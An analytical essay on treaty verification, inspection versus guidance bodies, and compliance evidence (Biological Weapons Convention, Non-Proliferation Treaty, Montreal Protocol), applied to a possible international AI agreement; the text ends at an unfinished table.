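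In their account, states accept hard law because it makes promises believable. A government that breaks a binding rule does more damage to its reputation and may face a penalty, so others can rely on its word. Hard law also lets an outside body settle questions the negotiators did not foresee. Soft law is quicker to agree and easier to revise, which helps when governments are unsure how much a rule will burden them. It also lets countries with different interests reach a more limited agreement when they could not agree on a full treaty.

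A state also gives up less sovereignty under soft law. The mildest loss is having to accept an outcome that the government would not have chosen. The loss is greater when a state gives up authority over a whole area of policy, and greatest when outsiders come between a government and its own citizens or territory. Handing authority to an outside body is an especially serious loss because nobody can be sure how the body will use it later. Abbott and Snidal expect the loss of sovereignty to be large in matters of national security.

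The most intrusive inspections concern weapons, where states have the most sovereignty to lose, because a believable promise also brings the greatest benefit there. A state that secretly builds a bomb gains a great deal and leaves its neighbours worse off, so they want proof that it isn't building one. A state that runs its reactors badly mostly endangers itself, so governments have been content with advice. The theory is harder to use for prediction, because nobody can measure a loss of sovereignty in advance, and it is easy to assume that the loss would have been large whenever states chose soft law.

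Hard and soft law can also interfere with each other. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat them as possible antagonists as well as alternatives and complements. For example, states fought over Codex standards after the WTO made them a benchmark.

### Inspectors who see too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state is reluctant to give inspectors full access because those who come to look for banned weapons may also learn where its defences are weak. The other side could use that knowledge to attack it or to win an arms race. The shortage of arms control agreements is usually explained by the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

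Their model has two states. One might arm in secret, and the other monitors it and can respond with force, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The agreement has to deter the first state from cheating, which requires that:

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects secret arming in a given period, λ is the chance that the arming succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of arming. G is the value to the cheating state of having the new weapons rather than facing punishment. S is what the two states together save by keeping the agreement, which is also the most the cheating state can lose. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later gains and losses. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the agreement ends if the monitoring state detects the arming or the finished weapons appear. The right side is the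 expected gain minus the cost.

For example, if δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 7 and k = 0.18, the right side is 1.08 and τ has to be at least 0.5. If the weapons take twice as long to build, so that λ is 0.1, a detection chance of about 17% is enough. Slow, conspicuous weapons programmes are therefore easier to limit than fast ones.

Sometimes satellites and spies can detect enough without any help from the other state. If they cannot, the state has to open up, and the agreement must then be safe for it too. As inspectors see more, the monitoring state could expect to do better in a conflict, and beyond some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its side of the bargain. A deal with inspections is possible only if:

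τ_min ≤ τ_max

The lower limit, τ_min, is the smallest detection chance that deters cheating. The upper limit, τ_max, is the highest detection chance possible before inspections reveal so much that the monitoring state would break the agreement. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, there would be no upper limit, and in the model the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

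The gap between the limits depends on the weapon and on the country. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making it into bombs. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants, but to check the second they might have to search many military bases for work that is quick and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspection is also less dangerous for a country with a free press and privately owned plants than for one where the army runs the plants and the government hides the state of the economy.

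They test the argument on three periods. Iraq had ended its banned programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use them to overthrow him. His fear had some basis, as American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

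Coe and Vaynman estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they do not show that fear of exposure caused all of it. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, such as legislators who would reject any treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because each side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks. This is plausible for the Soviet Union but hard to prove in general. A more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, although it also stresses the balance between transparency and secrecy.

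### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and its members have argued about adding them for more than thirty years. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and full of disputed passages. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported this text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

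The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley (2001), argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that inspectors would find little and might expose a great deal of sensitive information. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Chemical weapons ingredients have to be made in recognisable plants, so an undeclared plant would itself arouse suspicion, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. Inspectors would therefore be choosing sites almost at random from a list that was itself almost random, and most of the sites would be in countries unlikely to cheat.

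Mahley also said the visits could reveal how large a company thinks its market is, which shows in a plant's capacity, and how its equipment is laid out, which may be what lets it produce more cheaply than its rivals. He said the United States had more to lose than anyone else in the talks because it had the most extensive declared biological defence programme. Six weeks later *The New York Times* reported that this programme included secret projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts.

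Mahley's main argument for the rejection was that his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If that was right, no amount of openness would have reached Coe and Vaynman's τ_min, and there was no trade-off between verification and secrecy to make, although people often cite the rejection as a case of secrecy preventing verification. The conclusion may have been too pessimistic, since a visit can deter cheating without giving certainty, and the Soviet programme showed how much a state could hide when no visits took place.

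The US decision to reject the protocol was not inevitable either. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Secretary of State Colin Powell thought the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Most countries did not want to continue without the United States, and the delegates could not agree on a final report because they disagreed about whether to blame the United States.

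Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Donald Trump surprised them by telling the UN that he would lead an effort to enforce it with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening rather than dwell on the details. The proposal had few details. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), when US officials explained the idea in Geneva in December 2025, they suggested that AI could help states fill in forms and flag worrying research, and mentioned verification only briefly.

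The working group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. By February 2026 its members agreed that they should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should cover. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States wanted the new group to concentrate on the convention's core bans, while many other delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding".

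At the end of that session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to the secretariat's count in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because no state has to stand by its agreement to a paragraph unless all of them accept the whole report. The remaining disputes included export controls. Some states want easier access to biological technology, and others want to keep their right to refuse a sale, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

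The last planned session opened on 7 December 2026. Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). At best, the session would produce a recommendation to discuss verification further after a review conference in 2027.

### Managed access and private property

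Managed access is the main method for raising τ_max, because it lets inspectors investigate a suspicion while the state hides unrelated things. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the most detailed rules for it in its provisions on challenge inspections, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

The state first briefs the inspectors and tells them which areas it considers sensitive. The two sides then negotiate how much access the inspectors get to each area. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention and their breakdown products, which keeps the formulas of other substances secret. It can also let inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. If they may enter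 20 buildings out of 100, they have an 80% chance of missing a workshop hidden in one building.

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden does not involve a breach. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to conceal a breach. The inspection team may not include nationals of the accusing or accused state, and every member state tells the OPCW beforehand which proposed inspectors it accepts, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

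No member has requested a challenge inspection, so these rules are untested. The IAEA regularly uses managed access under the Additional Protocol, which is better evidence that the method is practical, though most of those visits are routine and the host has little reason to be hostile.

The convention's inspectors also needed access to privately owned factories. The US Constitution restricts searches of private property, so Congress passed a law in 1998 on how international inspectors could enter American plants. Under this law, which appears in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must first ask the owner, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government goes to a judge, who must promptly issue a warrant if the visit meets the convention's rules. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal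 search warrant, so it must show probable cause that someone has broken the law, and another country's suspicions might not be enough to do that.

The law also bars inspectors from research, pricing, patent and personnel data unless the convention requires access. No sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States, so other members have to rely on tests done inside the country. The President can reject an individual inspector, and no court may review the decision (govinfo). He can also refuse any inspection that he thinks may threaten national security. The convention gives a member no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a President who refused one would probably put the United States in breach.

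These conditions have not stopped routine inspections of American chemical plants, and those on warrants and notice are a workable model for company-owned AI sites. The list of excluded data would suit AI less well, because an inspector may need a developer's research files, which chemical inspectors can often do without, to find out how it trained a model.

### Unequal duties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires much more of some members than of others. In the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany, worried that inspectors would burden their nuclear industries and leak commercial secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states escaped inspection. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear facilities, except those of direct importance to national security. Britain made a similar offer, and the other three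 nuclear-weapon states followed later.

These voluntary offers were mainly a gesture of fairness, since the IAEA learns little by counting civilian fuel in a country that already has nuclear weapons. The treaty compensates the other members with access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Many of those members think the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept that promise. India has always given the treaty's inequality as a reason for staying out.

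The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to all its members, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile under international inspection in 2023. Equal duties are easier to defend, but it is harder to get powerful states to accept them. Those that do may add exceptions in their own laws, as the United States did.

An AI agreement could not easily copy the nuclear bargain. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, so inspectors who visited only other countries would miss most frontier models.

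### AI secrets and who should inspect them

An AI laboratory's most valuable secrets are its model weights and its training methods. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Knowing the training methods would help a rival build its next model. Both are trade secrets, and they become military secrets as armed forces and intelligence agencies start to depend on the models.

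*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty with technology that has both civilian and military uses: states want to limit a costly military competition without losing the civilian benefits. AI adds a danger for the inspected side, because an inspector with full access might copy the model itself. A nuclear inspector may learn how an enrichment plant works but cannot take the plant away. Private ownership helps a little, since a company's data centre probably contains fewer unrelated military secrets than an army base. Technical checks that reveal less to the inspector could help more, if they work.

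Another suggestion is to choose inspectors who have less to gain. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues for a leading role for countries without frontier laboratories, such as Australia. Inspectors from a country with such laboratories might go easy on them, or use a visit to spy on a competitor. Australia has no frontier laboratories to favour or to improve with stolen methods. It also has experience, as it hosts 21 monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty. In 1996, when the consensus rule allowed a single state to block that treaty's text, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly instead.

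The Lowy Institute admits that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. The argument is also more convincing for training methods than for weights, because a country with no frontier model could use a stolen one immediately, and might gain more from it than a country that already had something similar. Inspectors from a country without a frontier model could also pass secrets to an ally or sell them.

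Finding inspectors with enough expertise would also be difficult, because many of the people who best understand how to train a frontier model work for the American and Chinese companies that an agreement would cover. The chemical treaty bars only nationals of the two states in dispute from inspecting. If an AI body excluded everyone from the leading countries, both sides might trust its inspectors, but those inspectors could struggle to recognise a breach.

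## Which kind of body achieves better compliance?

Compliance rates are a poor way to compare inspection bodies with guidance bodies. The average country satisfies ICAO's auditors on 69% of their questions, while the IAEA's Board has found only six states in non-compliance in its history. An audit score adds up the answers to hundreds of questions, while the Board votes on a single serious charge, so the nuclear record can look much better without showing that states comply more with nuclear rules.

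A treaty can also have a good compliance record because it requires little. Researchers who study environmental treaties call a problem benign when governments want much the same thing, and malign when their interests conflict. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of this research, some analysts consider the ozone problem benign for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. The Community's quick compliance may be due more to the nature of the problem than to the treaty.

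It is also hard to tell whether a treaty causes compliance, because states choose whether to join. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) compares this selection problem to a badly designed drug trial. If doctors let people choose whether to take a drug, and only the sick take it, the drug's users will be less healthy than everyone else even if the drug works. With treaties the bias usually runs the other way, because the states that join tend to be the ones that would have behaved well anyway.

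Good inspectors can also make a compliance record look worse. A body that never checks has no breaches to report, so when it starts checking, known breaches rise even if actual breaches fall.

### Two explanations for broken promises

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the more optimistic case in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states generally mean to keep their treaties, and that most breaches come from unclear rules, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change a country's practices. They considered sanctions a poor remedy for these problems, because sanctions are expensive for the countries that impose them and powerful states can usually avoid them. They thought an international body would do better to clarify the rules, ask governments to explain themselves and help them build the capacity they lack. Scholars call this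 the managerial school.

In a 1996 reply, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, of the enforcement school, doubted that the good news about compliance was good news about cooperation. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In a shallow agreement, a state has little to gain by cheating and will probably comply without any threat. In a deeper one, each member gains more by cheating while the others keep their word, so the penalty has to be larger too. High compliance without punishment may therefore show only that governments have avoided ambitious treaties.

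The enforcement argument is hard to test because its supporters can call any treaty shallow once it has worked without penalties. A fair test needs an estimate of what the members would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe directly.

The two schools also seem to have different breaches in mind. Many aviation authorities fail ICAO's questions because they have too few trained inspectors, a shortage that a fine would not fix. Iraq hid its enrichment programme on purpose, so training would not have helped. Mexico had both American technical help and the pressure of lost market share when it recovered its aviation rating, so its case fits either theory.

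### When does cheating pay?

Where a breach is deliberate, a simple calculation shows why inspection and enforcement depend on each other. A state that cares only about its expected gains and losses will cheat if:

G > p × L

G is what a state gains by cheating, p is the chance that others detect the cheating, and L is the penalty the state then suffers, such as sanctions or the loss of an ally. Suppose G is 10, and the state keeps this gain even if it is caught.

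| Inspection and penalty | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inspection, light penalty | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Strong inspection, light penalty | 90% | 8 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Weak inspection, heavy penalty | 20% | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Strong inspection, heavy penalty | 90% | 40 | 36 | No |

A penalty of 8 would not deter this state even if inspectors caught every violation, because the state gains more than that by cheating. If detection stayed at 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 50. Governments can threaten a penalty that large, but the state may not believe them. A state with an ally on the Security Council can reasonably doubt that governments will act on what the inspectors find. If it puts the chance at one in four, the expected penalty in the last row falls from 36 to 9, which is again less than it gains by cheating.

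According to NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, an arms control agreement's viability may depend on how soon the parties detect a serious violation, as well as on their ability to detect it and their response. If inspectors catch a weapons programme early enough for others to stop it, the cheat keeps its gain of 10 only when it escapes detection. With a 90% chance of detection, its expected gain is 1, so a secret programme that costs 2 to run is not worth starting, even with no further penalty. This is the best argument that inspection can deter on its own, though somebody still has to stop the programme.

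### Which features of treaties seem to work?

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest test of these ideas in 2022. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 with better methods. According to Poirier and Hoffman's guide for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security.

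Poirier and Hoffman compared four features that negotiators can write into treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. They conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

This result gives little guidance on whether intrusive inspection works, although it appears to clearly favor the enforcement school and count against inspection, which is a form of oversight. "Oversight" can mean an inspector weighing plutonium or a committee reading a government's report on its own prisons, and the second kind is far more common in human rights treaties.

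The method also limits what the pooled figures can show. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A Z-statistic depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data, so a result near zero may mean that a treaty failed or that nobody has studied it well enough. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge both possibilities.

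It is also unclear what counts as enforcement. The review's research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside legal penalties and fines. Under that definition, a public list like FATF's would be a form of enforcement, which seemed to help. If it counted as transparency, it would belong with the features that did not seem to help. The review does not cover FATF's actual list or Codex standards, because neither FATF's recommendations nor Codex standards are treaties. It compares treaties only with one another, so it cannot rank inspection bodies against guidance bodies that rely on voluntary rules.

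In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier explained that trade and finance treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism. One likely reason is that trading partners can punish each other without one. An exporter notices a new barrier as soon as it loses sales, and its government can respond with tariffs, so the chance of detection and the penalty are already high. When a government mistreats its own citizens, foreign exporters lose no money, so other governments have less reason to retaliate.

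The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

Transparency may still help in some places. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement knew they could not get trade sanctions, so they relied on public reports of each country's climate goals and progress. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a study suggesting that this approach works best on the countries with the strongest commitments. Publicity would then help hold willing governments to their plans but do little to move reluctant ones.

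### Do treaties change states or select them?

Pooling many studies does not remove the selection problem if the original studies share it. Political scientists have debated this problem most thoroughly over Article VIII of the IMF's treaty. A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict ordinary international payments, such as a company's purchase of foreign currency to pay for imports. The IMF neither directly rewards states for accepting nor directly punishes them for refusing, so the case comes close to testing what a legal promise can do by itself.

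Beth Simmons opened the debate in 2000 with data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences, she estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She argued that governments complied to protect their reputation, because investors would take the promise seriously and lose trust in a government that broke it.

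Von Stein used the same data to argue that most of this effect came from selection. Among countries that went on to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing, by which time they behaved much like existing signatories. The IMF had encouraged this order, generally pressing members to remove their restrictions before signing. Some of the countries' motives, such as a government's commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset, so von Stein built a model that estimated the decision to sign together with later behaviour and allowed for hidden causes that affected both. In this model, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

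She did not conclude that the treaty was useless. If joining takes enough effort to put off governments that do not mean to comply, investors can tell from membership which governments are serious, even if the treaty does not change anyone's behaviour.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both attract countries already inclined to comply and constrain them after they sign. A government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis, or lose an election to people who like the rule less, and the treaty may still limit what the country does. They also thought that when a country changed its policies in order to sign, the treaty had influenced it, and that von Stein had wrongly counted such changes against the treaty.

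Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's model included a variable that predicted signing almost perfectly, so its estimates were unreliable however much data she had. She had also changed how the model handled the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins made only that change to the original model, with no correction for hidden causes, the estimated effect one year after the last restriction fell to 12.4 points. Their replication of von Stein's full model gave 12.9. Most of the drop that she attributed to selection therefore came from the change in how the model handled time.

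Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, which paired signatories with similar countries that had not signed, based on past restrictions and signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. They found suitable partners for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and matching cannot correct for unmeasured causes.

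More than a decade later, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the dispute with a model that allowed for hidden causes but made fewer rigid assumptions about them. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 points for the countries that signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for those that did not, because the non-signatories would have had to change their behaviour more. Braumoeller and colleagues took this gap as evidence of selection, but they also found that the effect on signatories lasted about a decade, much longer than either side had thought.

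So both sides were partly right, and a promise without penalties seems to have a small but lasting effect. Relying on any single estimate is risky, though, because competent researchers using much the same data got answers ranging from almost nothing to 27 points.

### Has the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked?

The stakes are much higher in the nuclear case, and the data are worse. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and those that did kept their programmes secret, so historians disagree about when some of them began and ended. Reclassifying two or three countries can change a study's result. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 quantitative studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no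 significant relationship.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with selection into the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then paired members with non-members that had similar estimates. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. They also calculated that a hidden cause would have to be quite strong to reverse this finding.

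CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can fully separate the treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it. Some countries joined because they had no interest in nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but gave in to pressure from allies or the offer of civilian nuclear technology. The two groups look the same in the data, and a government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it.

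Selection cannot easily explain another group, states where one government signs willingly but its successor wants nuclear weapons. The new leaders did not choose the treaty, but leaving it would reveal their intentions, so it may restrain the state long after the people who signed it have gone.

The treaty may also work differently at different stages of proliferation. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, treats proliferation as a process that a state can begin, complete or reverse. The wider non-proliferation regime discouraged states without a programme from starting one, but states that already had a programme were less likely to give it up. Perhaps the regime deters less committed states, so those that start a programme anyway are the most determined.

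### Inspection apart from enforcement

Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is exactly right, it does not show how much inspectors contributed. Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty brings a legal promise, safeguards, access to civilian technology and the risk of sanctions, all at once. Supporters of the treaty credit several of these together. Their arguments in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* include better information about other states' activities, more serious consequences for cheating, and domestic politics. The figures cannot separate the effect of inspection from the other effects, because the treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection.

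None of these studies isolates the effect of inspection. That would require comparing states that admitted inspectors with similar states that did not, under the same obligations and penalties. The Additional Protocol comes closest to allowing this comparison, because only some treaty members have accepted it, but states with something to hide are presumably less willing to accept it. The same bias probably affects strict agreements in general. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, which covers 1976 to 2020, found that states were slower to join disarmament treaties that imposed stronger obligations.

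The effects of guidance bodies should be easier to measure than those of inspection bodies, because their audits and reviews regularly produce results that can be compared. ICAO could learn a lot by choosing at random which countries to audit first, then comparing them with those not yet audited. An inspection body that looks for secret weapons lacks comparable results, because its most important successes are the weapons programmes that countries decide not to start.

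How well inspection appears to work also depends on which outcome is measured. A study that measures only whether a state got the bomb must count North Korea as a failure. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, object that this overlooks detection, which they regard as itself a critical function of the treaty and the IAEA. Their argument is fair to the inspectors, but the system as a whole still failed in North Korea, because the other members wanted the warning so that they could prevent the bomb.

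The evidence therefore does not favor either kind of body overall, and the better choice depends on the breach that the body has to prevent. If a government wants to comply but lacks trained staff, a guidance body can help it without any right of entry. A government that could gain a great deal by cheating in secret will be deterred only if it expects to be caught and to face serious consequences, and inspectors can only expose the cheating.

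## Which features suit a technology whose risks are still poorly understood?

A treaty is easier to design when governments agree on what they want to prevent. Chemical inspectors look for listed chemicals, and aviation auditors look for missing safety rules. But governments disagree about which dangers of AI are serious. They can also see little of what other countries' developers are doing, and the technology may have changed by the time a treaty takes effect. These problems need different remedies, most of which governments have already tried in other fields.

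### Three kinds of uncertainty

The risk that AI will help people make biological weapons involves three kinds of uncertainty. The first is about harm. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), AI is gradually lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use a biological agent, but the size of the danger is still poorly understood. The second is about behaviour, because even if every government agreed on the danger, each would still not know whether its rivals were keeping dangerous models under control. The third is about the pace of change, since a rule that suits this year's models may not suit next year's.

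In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal offer a way to match such problems to features of an agreement. They assume that governments design institutions deliberately, to serve their own interests, and that governments worry about bad surprises. They derive 16 predictions from these assumptions, which they call conjectures because they did not prove them formally.

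When states are unsure how others are behaving, the theory expects them to set up a central body that gathers information. This resembles a system in which merchants relied on a central record of who had cheated in earlier deals. Such a body also helps a state tell deliberate cheating from an excusable lapse, so that the state does not retaliate by mistake.

Koremenos and colleagues use "uncertainty about the state of the world" to mean uncertainty about the consequences of what states do. For AI, this includes uncertainty about both harm and the pace of change. They expect states to respond by pooling research and making their agreement flexible. The two are worth separating for AI because research can reduce ignorance about today's models but cannot reveal what developers will invent in three years.

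| What governments do not know | Feature that should help | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the harm is | Joint research, and a treaty that begins with general duties | The IPCC, the Vienna Convention on ozone |
| What other countries are doing | A central body that collects and checks evidence | The nuclear test-ban network |
| How fast the technology will change | Limits that members can revise without a new treaty | The Montreal Protocol |

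The features are poor substitutes for one another. A government that can revise a limit every year still does not know whether its rival is obeying it, and Koremenos and colleagues say that flexibility does not reduce uncertainty about behaviour. The features can also conflict. The theory predicts that states facing an unknown future will want vetoes as well as flexibility, but a rule is hard to revise quickly if any member can block the change.

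States may also be uncertain about what other states want. A state that accepts inspectors gives some evidence of its intentions before they inspect anything, because a government that planned to cheat would be less willing to let them in. An offer of access would therefore be informative even if the inspectors did not yet know exactly what to look for.

### What real agreements contain

Koremenos later tested the theory in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), using 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. One team of coders recorded the problems each group of states faced and another recorded what each agreement contained, so that neither could fit its answers to the other's.

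The data fit the prediction about flexibility well. Some form of flexibility appears in 96% of the agreements, according to the book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*. About 70% let members withdraw, and 19% have an escape clause for emergencies. More than 80% of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

An end date can persuade hesitant states to join. During the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the end date that countries without nuclear weapons wanted. The negotiators compromised on 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. But an end date can interrupt inspection. When the START nuclear arms treaty expired in December 2009, American inspectors lost access to Russian missile bases for more than a year, until a successor treaty took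 effect.

In *Monitoring provisions*, another chapter of the book, Koremenos reports that 60% of the agreements provide for some monitoring, including 89% of disarmament agreements but no monetary ones. International organisations help monitor 63% of disarmament agreements, but fewer than a quarter of other security agreements. As the theory predicts, monitoring is more common when states are unsure how others will behave.

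However, the data did not support the broader claim that this uncertainty leads states to hand tasks to a central body. Koremenos found that the choice between outside monitors and self-reporting depends on whether states are unsure about each other's behaviour and have a reason to cheat. Where nobody gains by cheating, states often manage with less formal arrangements. For AI, this favours outside inspectors for rules that would make a developer lose its lead, and self-reporting for rules that most developers would follow anyway.

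These findings describe how states write agreements but don't show that the agreements work. The sample also leaves out failed negotiations, which people negotiating AI agreements would especially want to learn from. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, criticises earlier work for relying heavily on the finished institutions as evidence. A feature that suits a problem well may still have entered the treaty for another reason, such as a late-night compromise. *Design in Context* (2014) adds that the theory neglects earlier agreements between the same states, although negotiators are likely to reuse terms that have worked before.

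### Agreeing on a framework before the limits

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The evidence was incomplete and producers disputed it. The convention therefore required members to take "appropriate measures" and cooperate on research, but did not limit any chemical.

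Two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. They had not proved that CFCs caused it, and other researchers were still collecting the decisive measurements when governments met in Montreal in September 1987 and agreed to limit CFCs. The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their consumption of CFCs to half its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. The convention had given governments a forum and a common body of research, so they could agree on limits within 30 months.

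The same approach has done much less for the climate. The UN climate convention of 1992 also began with general duties, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew from it, and global emissions continued to rise. CFCs were easier to limit because a few companies made most of them and could develop substitutes, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. A framework treaty makes it easier for states to begin cooperating, but they may go no further if the next step is expensive.

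AI has few leading producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did. But many industries want to use it, as they do fossil fuels, and nobody sells a harmless substitute for it. A framework treaty on AI could probably attract many members quickly, but their joining would be little indication of whether they would accept limits later.

### Limits that members can tighten

The most unusual part of the ozone treaty is a procedure for tightening its limits without asking each member to ratify the change. Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out how such an adjustment works:

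1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes, at least once every four years.
2. A member proposes a new limit, and the secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before they meet.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, they may adopt the change by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
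4. The UN notifies every member of the decision. Six months later it normally binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

A government that objects to the new limit must either comply or leave the treaty. The procedure greatly changed the timetable for industrialised countries within five years.

| Meeting | Limit on CFC consumption, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
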